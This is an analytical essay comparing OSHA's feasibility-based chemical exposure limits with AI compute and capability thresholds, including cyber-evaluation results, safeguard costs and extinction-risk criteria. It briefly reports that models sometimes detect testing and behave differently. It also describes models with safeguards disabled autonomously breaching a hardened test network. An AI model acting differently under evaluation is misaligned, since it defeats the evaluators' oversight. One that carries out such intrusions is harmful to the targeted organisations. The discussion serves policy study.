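This episode also shows that a short delay is feasible for one company, at least one near the front. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause partly because stopping alone seemed too costly, but nine months later it chose to stop one important activity for six weeks. That is little evidence that it could sustain the pause of several years that Karnofsky thought the old policy might require.

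The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a much longer slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. Lifland and his colleagues believe that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Because America's lead over China is far shorter than that, they think an international agreement would probably be needed too. They would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, a judgment that the present policy also leaves to the company.

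## Whether compute and capability can be measured as exposure is

Anyone who thought OSHA's chromium limit was too weak could cite the agency's own estimate of how many deaths would still occur under it. Critics of an AI threshold set by feasibility could make the same kind of argument only if the relation between harm and training compute, or a score on a test of dangerous abilities, were known about as well as it is for chromium exposure.

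### How an air limit works

*Chromium (VI)*, a standard in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, sets out how employers may measure exposure. Employers who follow its sampling schedule must take enough air samples near workers' noses and mouths to describe a full shift for each job and work area. If they sample only some workers, they must choose those with the highest expected exposure. The method must be accurate to within 25%, with 95% confidence, from the action level upward. At a true concentration of 5 µg/m³, the legal limit, nearly all readings should fall between 3.75 and 6.25 µg/m³. Employers must repeat the sampling every six months where exposure reaches the action level, every three months where it exceeds the limit, and whenever a change in the work might raise exposure. Workers or their representatives may watch the sampling.

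A microgram of a given chromium compound also does the same damage in any decade, so OSHA could use the deaths of past chromate workers to predict the risk to future workers.

Such predictions are imprecise. Regulators often have to infer the effect of low exposures from people who breathed much more of the substance, and the answer depends on the curve they assume between dose and deaths. OSHA's upper estimate of deaths at the chosen limit is four and a half times its lower estimate.

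Exposure also varies from shift to shift. OSHA judges compliance from individual measurements, so a single sample can overstate or understate a workplace's usual exposure. But more samples and longer studies would reduce most of these errors.

### Counting the operations

Developers can count training compute about as accurately as employers can measure chromium. One method multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. Another uses the model's design and a rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would come to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold.

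The European Commission (2025) devotes an annex of its guidelines on general-purpose models to this calculation. Developers may use either method if the result is accurate to within 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Since the compute behind frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, an error of 30% amounts to only two months of growth.

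People disagree more about what to count, for example in distillation, where a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out the cost of its teacher, DeepSeek-R1. Guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would allow this omission. The EU's guidelines count the teacher's compute toward the distilled model's total, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

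Casper and colleagues would count all the compute a developer uses to produce the final system, with two main exceptions. They would exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, so that developers can't reduce their regulatory burden by skipping safety tests. They would also exclude the compute used to make freely available models and data, because records of it are often poor and anyone can already use the results. The second exception leaves a gap because a company that distills someone else's open model would report only its own compute, however capable the resulting model. Air sampling avoids this problem because a sampler on a welder's collar also collects fumes from a colleague's torch.

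Nobody independently checks developers' compute totals. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU and the now-revoked American order both relied on figures that developers reported themselves. Software can recognize AI training in a data center with 95% accuracy, but researchers have shown this only where the operator cooperates. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters that track operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging rather than to resist tampering. Purpose-built meters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use.

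Employers measure their own workers' exposure, just as AI developers measure their own compute and capability. The difference is that workers can watch the exposure sampling, and an inspector can repeat it with a pump and a filter.

### Compute has no fixed potency

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same level of ability with less compute each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the reduction at about threefold a year and gives the example of a model that took 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022 but would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

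Other estimates differ widely:

| Source | Yearly fall in compute for a given ability | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* | 1.6-fold | Algorithms alone, with data and model size held fixed |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) | 6-fold | Models at the frontier of ability |
| Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* | 10-fold | A best guess covering all of training |
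| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 60-fold | Catching up with an ability that an earlier model already had |

The tenfold figure comes from Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. He gives an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold, and finds that the error bars on published estimates run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Researchers have to work backward from finished models, and companies often keep their compute secret. Benchmarks also stop being useful once models score near the top, which makes long trends hard to follow. Ho describes a criticism that one of his own papers may have overestimated the growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

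The gain may also depend on the amount of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The paper extrapolates that two such changes, which help more at larger scales, could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. The extrapolation is long, from experiments of at most 10^18 FLOP to models of about 10^23.

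If the finding holds, a compute threshold may go out of date more slowly as a ceiling than as a trigger. Under a ceiling, developers would lose the gains from scaling up, so models below it might improve more slowly than past trends suggest. Under a trigger, developers would keep training larger models and could distill them into smaller ones. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation that Ho cites, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of its training compute.

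Developers can also spend compute after training, when the model runs, by letting it reason for longer, try a problem many times or use software tools. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it makes repeated attempts. None of the compute thresholds Ansari reviews counts compute used this way. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running models to reach a given benchmark score had fallen five- to tenfold a year.

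This has already weakened the link between training compute and capability. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, because it focused on the later stages of training a smaller model. A threshold set between those two amounts of compute would have covered only GPT-4.5, the older model.

However, running a model for longer does not always avoid oversight. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that if a dangerous result takes a lot of computation when the model is run, it may be possible only in large data centers, which governments would already be monitoring under the treaty he envisions.

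### A threshold that would have to move both ways

Suppose a government sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, and the compute used for frontier models grows fourfold a year. To keep covering models with the same ability, the government would have to divide the threshold by three every year, which would lower it to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP after three years. To keep covering only frontier models, it would have to multiply the threshold by four every year, which would raise it to 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP over the same period, 1,728 times the lower figure.

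The gap is probably widening faster than that. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth of frontier training compute at fivefold a year since 2020. A threshold that followed the frontier would then reach 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP after three years. The threshold that keeps ability constant depends on which estimate of progress is right:

| Yearly fall in compute for a given ability | Threshold after three years | Gap from one that follows the frontier |
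|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP | About 500 times |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP | About 3,400 times |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 27,000 times |
| 10-fold | 10^22 FLOP | 125,000 times |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP | 27 million times |

The last row is best read as a warning against projecting a very fast trend for long, since a single H100 could perform that many operations in about 13 hours. Even without that row, the thresholds in the table differ by a factor of more than 200, although developers can count operations to within 30%.

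A threshold set at a fixed level of capability keeps risk roughly constant if society's defenses and the number of people who want to misuse a model stay the same. If the threshold instead rises with the frontier, the regulatory burden stays roughly constant because the rules still cover only a few rich companies. A threshold of 10^22 FLOP would cover a well-funded university laboratory.

Researchers have taken both sides. Barnett, who works at MIRI, writes that a ceiling must come down once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models beneath it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the European Commission also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, would use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than follow a fixed level of ability. About 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, so their approach already required a higher threshold. According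 to Ansari's hardware paper, they recommended 10^26 FLOP.

The AI Act leans toward measuring capability against the frontier. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the 10^25 threshold represents abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. By that definition, an ability that worried regulators in 2024 no longer counts once better models are common, even if it is just as dangerous.

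Keeping the threshold fixed is also a choice. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, then after three years a model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP would have abilities that once took 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP. More developers would also cross the threshold, so risk and burden would both rise.

Technical progress makes stricter exposure limits feasible. As plants improved their equipment, for example, the lowest feasible level of vinyl chloride fell toward the level that the health evidence called for. Progress in AI moves the feasible compute threshold away from the one that safety calls for. A regulator who kept setting the threshold at what developers could comfortably bear would keep raising it while each operation became more dangerous.

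### Scores that depend on the tester

A capability threshold avoids that conflict, because a model that can break into a well-defended network crosses the threshold however little compute was used to train it. But it is hard to establish what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues note that a frontier model's abilities depend on its context, instructions, tools and surrounding systems. A low score can therefore mean either that the model is weak or that the testers did not bring out its abilities.

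The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures cyber ability by how long human experts would need for the tasks a model can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models then improved faster than that projection too.

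AISI made the February estimate with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. A higher limit might have produced longer times. An air pump that runs twice as long collects twice as much chromium, but the laboratory divides by the volume of air and gets the same concentration. Testers have not agreed on a quantity to divide a model's score by.

Developers have also reported that models sometimes recognize when they are being tested. If a model then behaves differently, its score is a poor guide to how it will behave in use. An employer can distort exposure sampling by cleaning up before an inspection, but measuring the chromium collected on a filter does not change how much is there.

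The difficulty ratings of tests are not a dependable scale either. The security company Irregular gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor GPT-6 Astra a set of tasks that involve finding unknown flaws in real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
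| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The older model did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, and the newer model did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones. The difficulty ratings may reflect what is hard for people. A regulator who set a threshold at "solves hard tasks" could not assume that a model below the threshold was also weak at easier tasks, or that the difficulty levels were evenly spaced.

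### The Zero Energy tests

On December 1, 2026, AISI published the clearest example of a sudden change. Its hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for models to find.

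| Model | Completed runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its networks before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

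In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier test from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Within eight months, models were succeeding in every attempt against a strongly defended network.

Success on Zero Energy went from none to all between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but a measure of general ability rose much less abruptly. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the two models scored 162 and 166. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so the gap equals three to four months of progress at that rate.

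Part of the jump comes from the scoring. A 32-step attack succeeds only if every step does. A model that has a 90% chance at each step and cannot retry completes the whole attack about 3% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 72% of the time. Steady improvement at each step can therefore produce a sudden jump in the score. But a real attacker also needs every step to work, so the danger may jump in the same way, and a regulator who watched only the smooth index would have had little warning.

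The test conditions limit what the result shows about actual attacks. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the scores do not apply to the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

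Testing a model without its safeguards is reasonable, and OSHA does something similar. It defines exposure as what a worker would breathe without a respirator, and considers the respirator's protection separately. For aircraft painters, OSHA could count on respirators to reduce what they breathed from 25 µg/m³ to 5. There is no comparable figure for how much a model's safeguards reduce the chance of a successful attack.

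The main weakness of the test is that it doesn't measure how often the model would succeed against a real company whose staff were watching. Random error is a smaller problem. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions, which is about as precise as an air sample.

OpenAI defines its highest cyber threshold, "Critical", partly as the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" given only a general goal. In August 2026 it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and in November it rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical at launch. AISI considers its test results to support the rating for both Astra models. The tests could therefore show that these models had crossed a threshold defined in words. They could not have shown a model approaching it, because they gave no result between complete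 failure and complete success.

### The case for using these measures anyway

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these objections. Heim and Koessler still value compute because developers can measure it early and outsiders can verify it. Erben and colleagues argue that other measures available before release do worse on these points, even though the link between compute and capability has weakened.

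MIRI has a strong argument for limiting compute rather than ability, which is that a limit on ability may act too late. Barnett points out that a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it, and copies are easy to make. OSHA rarely has this problem, since an employer who finds too much chromium in the air can ventilate the building.

These arguments support using compute as a first filter. They give much less support to treating a particular number of operations as a safe dose. A filter can be wrong fairly often without doing much damage, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some testing, and regulators may still catch a dangerous model below the threshold in other ways.

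Another argument for capability tests is that governments and other outsiders can run them as well as developers can, as participants pointed out at a workshop during the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. According to the OECD's account, they also saw value in studies with human subjects, which can show how much a model helps people and not just how it scores on its own.

### What would give a feasible threshold a known risk

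Under the heading "Beware the analogy", the same account reports that participants doubted AI limits could soon be set as probabilities, as they are in nuclear power and aviation. Frontier systems are new and keep changing, there are few past incidents to learn from, and a general-purpose model can cause harm in too many ways to list. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds.

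It is fair to reply that a young industry can choose a target before it has much data. But the target describes the remaining risk only once someone has learned to estimate that risk. AI models also change faster than reactors do, so evidence about one generation may be out of date before researchers finish collecting it.

OSHA's figures show that AI regulators would need a measure of the hazard, a tested relation between that measure and actual harm, and an estimate of how much each safeguard protects. Cyberattacks are the most promising place to start, because they happen often enough to count. The workshop's participants noted that cybercrime is an established problem, while the risks from models that act on their own are newer.

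Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 break-ins a year at companies of a certain kind, and 20 succeed. Researchers compare test scores with real incidents and find that a model with a certain score, and no safeguards, would raise the success rate from 2% to 20%. If safeguards stop the model from helping in 90% of attempts, 38 break-ins succeed. If they stop it in only half, 110 succeed. A regulator who accepted the weaker safeguards because developers could not afford the stronger ones could then say that the decision would allow 72 more break-ins a year. These numbers are invented, but OSHA published the same kind of comparison for chromium limits of 1 and 5 µg/m³.

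The work needed for each part of the calculation has barely begun. Testers would have to report scores at several levels of spending, since a single score doesn't show how much effort went into it. They would also need networks with active defenders and some tests that developers have never seen. Companies would have to report attacks in which criminals used AI, including failed ones. Somebody would also have to track the number of attempts, because an attack that costs $168 in model use is likely to attract more people than one that takes a skilled team several weeks.

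Researchers would have to repeat the comparison as models and defenses changed, perhaps with every major release. The method would also work only for harms frequent enough to produce data. Researchers could not use incident records to estimate how often a model of a given ability leads to a catastrophe that has never happened.

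## Judging feasibility when the harm could be catastrophic

A regulator that set AI thresholds by feasibility would have to find out what safeguards cost and whether developers could afford them, much as OSHA does for ventilation. With AI, however, the regulator would accept whatever risk was infeasible to reduce further, and that risk could include a disaster that kills a large part of humanity.

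### Who holds the evidence

OSHA oversees more than 8 million worksites and can inspect only a fraction of them each year. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a Government Accountability Office report, describes how OSHA learns what is feasible. Its staff and contractors visit workplaces, generally without using the agency's inspection powers, so they see only those whose employers agree. OSHA can also survey an industry, but designing the survey and getting approval from the White House budget office takes at least a year. For its 1989 update of exposure limits, OSHA collected answers from 5,700 firms in its largest survey up to then.

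OSHA's evidence on feasibility has gaps, but no single employer controls it. If one plating shop says a limit can't be met, OSHA can visit another shop, ask an equipment supplier or read what a union submits. In frontier AI, a few companies build the models, run many of the tests and design most of the safeguards. Outside evaluators such as METR depend on those companies for access and may have to leave some of what they learn out of their reports.

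A regulator could watch a handful of frontier AI developers far more closely than OSHA can watch millions of worksites. GAO contrasts OSHA with the Mine Safety and Health Administration, which has to inspect every mine at least twice a year. Its inspectors already know the industry when the agency starts writing a rule. A government could permanently station inspectors at every frontier developer for a small fraction of the cost of doing so at every worksite OSHA covers. It would need a law that gave the inspectors access, and they would need enough expertise to understand what they saw.

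Without such access, a regulator would have to rely on companies with a stake in the answer. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society. The experts generally agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set and applied, and that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. They wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify, and did not want either companies or governments to set them alone. Where a threshold depends on feasibility, a developer also has a reason to overestimate the cost of safeguards.

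### What one safeguard cost

Anthropic has published cost figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check users' requests and the model's answers for potentially harmful content, particularly help with weapons. The first version increased the cost of running the model by 23.7% and raised the share of harmless requests that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic noted that this increase in refusals, about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant.

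The 2026 successor adds only about 1% to computing costs, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. During a month of real use, it refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

The computing power needed for filtering rose before it fell. Anthropic first replaced the separate filters for requests and answers with one that read both together, which increased computation by 50%. It then added a first stage that screens every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to the combined filter. This first stage needs very little additional computing power because it reuses calculations that the model has already made while writing its answer.

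Lower filter costs can change a finding of feasibility under OSHA's screening test, which has cutoffs of 1% of revenues and 10% of profits. Suppose a developer spends 40% of its revenue on running its models. The original filters would have cost it about 9.5% of revenue, far above OSHA's 1% cutoff, while the new ones would cost 0.4%. A regulator who had judged the filters unaffordable from the early figures would have been proved wrong about a year later, much as the forecasters were about vinyl chloride.

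The profit part of the screen would not work for a developer that was losing money, because any safeguard would cost more than the limit of 10% of profits. A regulator would have to look at revenue, or at whether investors would keep funding the company.

Other safeguards may be harder to adopt than these filters. Filters are software, and a company can redesign them in months. Protecting a model's weights from a foreign intelligence service might require new buildings, new hardware and much slower research. Anthropic also published these figures after building the filters, and no outsider could have measured the burden earlier. A regulator could require developers to report how much computation each safeguard uses, how many requests it wrongly refuses and how much delay it causes, and then reassess feasibility as the figures changed.

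### Binding every competitor at once

An OSHA limit binds every covered employer, so a company that pays for ventilation does not have to worry that an American rival will undercut it by not ventilating. Firms can therefore raise prices to recover some of the cost.

An AI company that acts alone has no such protection. Fortune (2026) reported that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, believes the chief executives of the main AI companies all want to "disarm" but cannot do so "unilaterally". He expects that competitors would quickly take their place and investors would remove them. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause. A law binding every developer in a country would remove this obstacle among them.

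Foreign competition limits this advantage. OSHA wrote in 2014 that foreign competition is one of the two main causes of radical change in an industry, along with changes in what customers want. It considered foreign competition a problem for manufacturers but not for construction, utilities, domestic transport or most services. AI companies sell a service, but customers can buy it from another country over the internet, so they are closer to manufacturers in this respect.

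One jurisdiction can still go first if the cost is modest. After a court struck down OSHA's 1989 limits, South Carolina, Minnesota, Tennessee, Vermont and Washington kept enforcing them and were still doing so in 2014. OSHA finds this kind of evidence particularly convincing because employers in those states met the stricter limits while competing with firms elsewhere that did not have to. An AI regulator could use evidence from stricter states and countries in the same way.

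The comparison is weakest on where the harm falls. If chromium plating moves abroad because of an American limit, American workers stop breathing chromium, although foreign workers may start. If the training of dangerous AI models moves abroad, Americans may remain in as much danger, and their government can no longer inspect it. A country can keep foreign models off its market, but it cannot by itself stop a foreign company from training them or selling them elsewhere.

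A national limit can therefore safely delay AI development by only about the length of the country's lead over foreign developers. A longer delay would require an agreement between governments. Russell thinks one is possible because every state has an interest in keeping AI safe and under human control, and he points to the agreements on nuclear safety and on the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. But industry had substitutes for those chemicals, and no country expected to gain military power by continuing to make the originals. Scribner (2026), in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, reports that the possible remedies all face "tremendous roadblocks".

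### The industry has to survive

Under OSHA's economic test, a limit is infeasible if it would "imperil the existence" of an industry. OSHA's eight reviews of existing standards found none that had threatened an industry's existence, and in 2014 the agency knew of no case in which one of its rules had eliminated an industry or changed its competitive structure. OSHA's forecasts that industries could afford its limits have held up, but the record also suggests that some industries could have afforded stricter ones.

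Some products have disappeared while the industries that used them survived. Lawsuits, environmental rules and OSHA standards together led companies to stop using asbestos in many applications and drove dyes made from benzidine, a carcinogen, off the American market. Insulation contractors and textile dyers switched to other materials. A few producers suffered serious losses, but OSHA does not think this kind of substitution makes a rule infeasible.

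The result of applying OSHA's feasibility test to AI would depend on how the regulator defined the industry. If the industry included all companies that sell or use AI, the regulator could prohibit the most powerful models, because most of these companies could continue with weaker ones. If it included only the few companies that develop frontier models, the same prohibition would fail the test because it would destroy the industry. Under either definition, the test could never justify halting the whole industry, however great the danger.

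This restriction is reasonable for most workplace hazards. When a plating shop closes, people lose jobs and useful products, and the danger at one shop rarely extends far beyond it. The restriction makes much less sense when the danger could destroy the industry and kill everyone who works in it or buys from it.

### Ten deaths per 1,000 and a 1% chance of killing everyone

OSHA's lower estimate of the risk at its chromium limit is 10 deaths per 1,000 workers over a 45-year working life, or a 1% risk for each worker. An AI system with a 1% chance of killing everyone over the same period would pose the same risk to each person.

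The two risks differ in how the deaths are distributed. Suppose 100,000 workers each have a 1% risk of dying from chromium, and the deaths are independent. About 1,000 will die, almost certainly between 900 and 1,100. A disaster with a 1% chance of killing all 100,000 also causes 1,000 deaths on average, but there is a 99% chance that nobody dies.

Because chromium kills gradually, researchers can count the deaths, regulators can lower the limit, and employers can compensate families. Human extinction caused by AI would leave nobody to correct the mistake and would prevent all future generations from existing. People who never chose to work with AI and gain little from it would bear the risk too. Koessler and colleagues note that regulators sometimes treat the consent of those affected as a reason to accept a risk. Chromium workers have given imperfect consent at best, since they may have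 few other jobs to choose from, but most of humanity has not been asked to accept the risk from AI.

The argument for treating equal risks equally is persuasive for accidents from which society recovers. A worker has no reason to prefer dying alone to dying with others, and a regulator who spends extra to prevent large accidents may have less to spend on small ones that kill more people in total. The argument is much less persuasive for extinction, because the loss is greater than the sum of the individual deaths.

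The period over which a risk is measured also matters. A 1% chance over 45 years is about 1 in 4,500 a year, while a 1% chance every year comes to 36% over 45 years.

### Criteria that tighten with the number of deaths

Some regulators use societal-risk criteria, which limit the probability of an accident according to how many people it would kill. Koessler and colleagues list the Dutch nuclear authority among regulators that use risk thresholds. Dutch rules limit the chance of a nuclear accident that directly kills at least 10 people to 1 in 100,000 a year. For an accident that kills n times as many people, the limit is n² times lower. An accident with 100 deaths kills 10 times as many, so the limit is 100 times lower, or 1 in 10 million a year.

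The table compares the Dutch rule with a neutral rule, under which the permitted probability falls only in proportion to the number of deaths. The last two rows extend both rules far beyond the accidents the Dutch wrote theirs for.

| Deaths | Neutral rule, yearly probability | Dutch rule, yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
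| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10^15 |
| 8 billion | 1 in 8 × 10^13 | 1 in 6 × 10^22 |

The neutral rule allows accidents of each size to cause the same average number of deaths a year, 0.0001. The Dutch rule allows accidents that kill 1,000 people to cause only a hundredth of that. It therefore gives large disasters more weight than their death tolls alone would.

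No regulator could use the figures in the last row, because nobody could show that a technology had less than a 1 in 6 × 10^22 yearly chance of killing everyone, and natural dangers such as asteroid impacts are far more likely to do so. But a 1 in 4,500 yearly chance of extinction is more than 10 billion times the limit set by even the neutral rule, which gives large disasters no extra weight.

Russell has proposed a less extreme number. In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he starts from one in 10 million a year as the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown. He reasons that the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion, and concludes that present AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. A 1% risk spread over 45 years would be 22,000 to 220,000 times his limit.

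His number is a judgment, since he treats extinction as only 10 to 100 times less acceptable than a meltdown, even though a meltdown might kill few people or none. His multiple implies that AI now carries a yearly extinction risk of about 0.1%, equivalent to a 10% risk spread evenly over a century.

Many people in the industry give estimates of at least 10%. For catastrophic harm in general, the interview attributes estimates of 25% to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, 20% to Elon Musk and 10% to Google's Sundar Pichai. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher among leading AI researchers. These are personal judgments, and nobody has a tested method for making them. They still matter for policy, because anyone who believes even the lowest of them would have to judge the risk unacceptable by the nuclear industry's safety standards.

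Such a strict criterion would be hard to enforce. A company required to show that its model had less than a one in 100 million chance of causing extinction would have to rely on assumptions that nobody could check. Regulators would do better to use the criterion indirectly, to set capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues advise for risk thresholds in general.

### Meeting a fixed limit or stopping

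In the *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted to a US Senate forum, Russell argues that developers should have to prove their systems are safe before release, whether or not they currently can. Makers of medicines and aircraft and builders of nuclear plants already have to do this. Because "safe" is too vague a requirement at present, he would start by requiring proof that a system will not do certain clearly unacceptable things, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers, revealing classified information or defaming real people. A system that crossed one of these "red lines" would have to be shut down immediately and removed from the market. This would apply to every copy of a model with openly published weights, so each copy would need built-in code that let a regulator switch it off.

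Russell's rule reverses OSHA's burden of proof. OSHA has to show that industry can meet a limit, so workers continue to bear the risk when nobody knows how to reduce exposure further. Russell would instead require the developer to keep a system off the market if nobody knows how to make it safe. In a speech reported by Fortune (2023), he said the rule "puts the existential risk on the company". Developers would then have a strong incentive to fund safety research.

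The main practical objection is that governments tend not to enforce limits that nobody can meet. No developer can now prove that a large language model will never defame anyone. Russell himself, in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), describes their inner workings as largely impossible to understand. His rule, applied literally, would remove every chatbot from the market. A government would more likely grant exemptions or accept weak evidence as proof. Similarly, smelters mostly failed to meet OSHA's lead limit, and the agency enforced its requirement for engineering controls leniently.

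This objection is strongest against red lines for harms that a court can remedy afterwards, such as defamation, and weaker against a short list of abilities that could lead to an irreversible disaster. Such a list would still need careful drafting. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards switched off, broke into the AI Security Institute's best-defended test network. Whether this crossed Russell's line on breaking into computers would depend on whether developers had to prove the model safe without its safeguards or only with them.

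A fixed limit could also deprive people of large benefits. Russell calls the potential benefits of safe, human-level AI enormous, and if AI speeds up medical research, a delay could lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a million deaths a year, and a strict limit delayed it by five years. The delay would cause 5 million deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points.

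An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits can thus justify a halt that OSHA's feasibility test would forbid, even without counting future generations. But the comparison assumes that the halt reduces the risk. If developers in another country continued, or if the companies did not use the time to make their systems safer, people would lose the benefits and gain little protection.

### Capping the cost of safety

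A government could take a middle course between OSHA's test and a fixed limit by deciding how much society should spend on safety and then reducing the risk as far as that budget allows. Gan (2026) models this choice for a single AI company in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In the model, the company initially uses 50% of its computing power to develop more capable models, 45% to serve customers and 5% for safety research. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to go from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts.

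In the model, the regulator tries to minimize the chance that people permanently lose control of AI while keeping within two limits. Customers may lose services worth no more than about two months of average use during this period, and no new capability may arrive more than 12 months late. If customers give up computing power for safety research, most of it early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the risk starts at 25%, it falls to 14%.

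These figures show what can happen when cost limits come before safety. The regulator does nearly as well as the budget allows and still accepts a chance of catastrophe between 14% and 51%. The 12-month deadline, which represents a rival that might overtake the company, rules out a longer halt, much as OSHA's test rules out limits that would threaten an industry's existence. The figures are not forecasts. Gan, an economist, took the starting assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and different assumptions about safety research would change the results.

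In the model, the effect of safety research on customers also depends on where its computing power comes from. It can come from serving customers or from work on more capable models. Taking it from capability work delays better models, but it also gives researchers more time to make each one safe. Gan finds that customers lose less service this way when capability research uses more than about 64% of computing power. According to one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. A regulator that counted only worse service for today's customers would overlook the option of taking computing power from capability work, which may reduce service less.

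The AI Futures Project proposes a ceiling on each month's risk, along with minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research. A monthly ceiling is closer to a fixed limit, because a company that reached it would have to slow down. But monthly risks add up, so a ceiling of 1% would allow a total risk of about 17% over 18 months. If the company slowed down and took 36 months while staying at the ceiling, the total would rise to about 30%. A monthly ceiling therefore needs a limit on total risk as well.

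### How long OSHA takes

GAO examined the 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. They took an average of 7 years and 9 months from the first public sign of work to the final rule. The slowest, for scaffolds on construction sites, took 19 years. Among the chemicals OSHA regulated after a full feasibility analysis, the cadmium standard took 5.2 years, the hexavalent chromium standard 12.6 and the butadiene standard 12.8.

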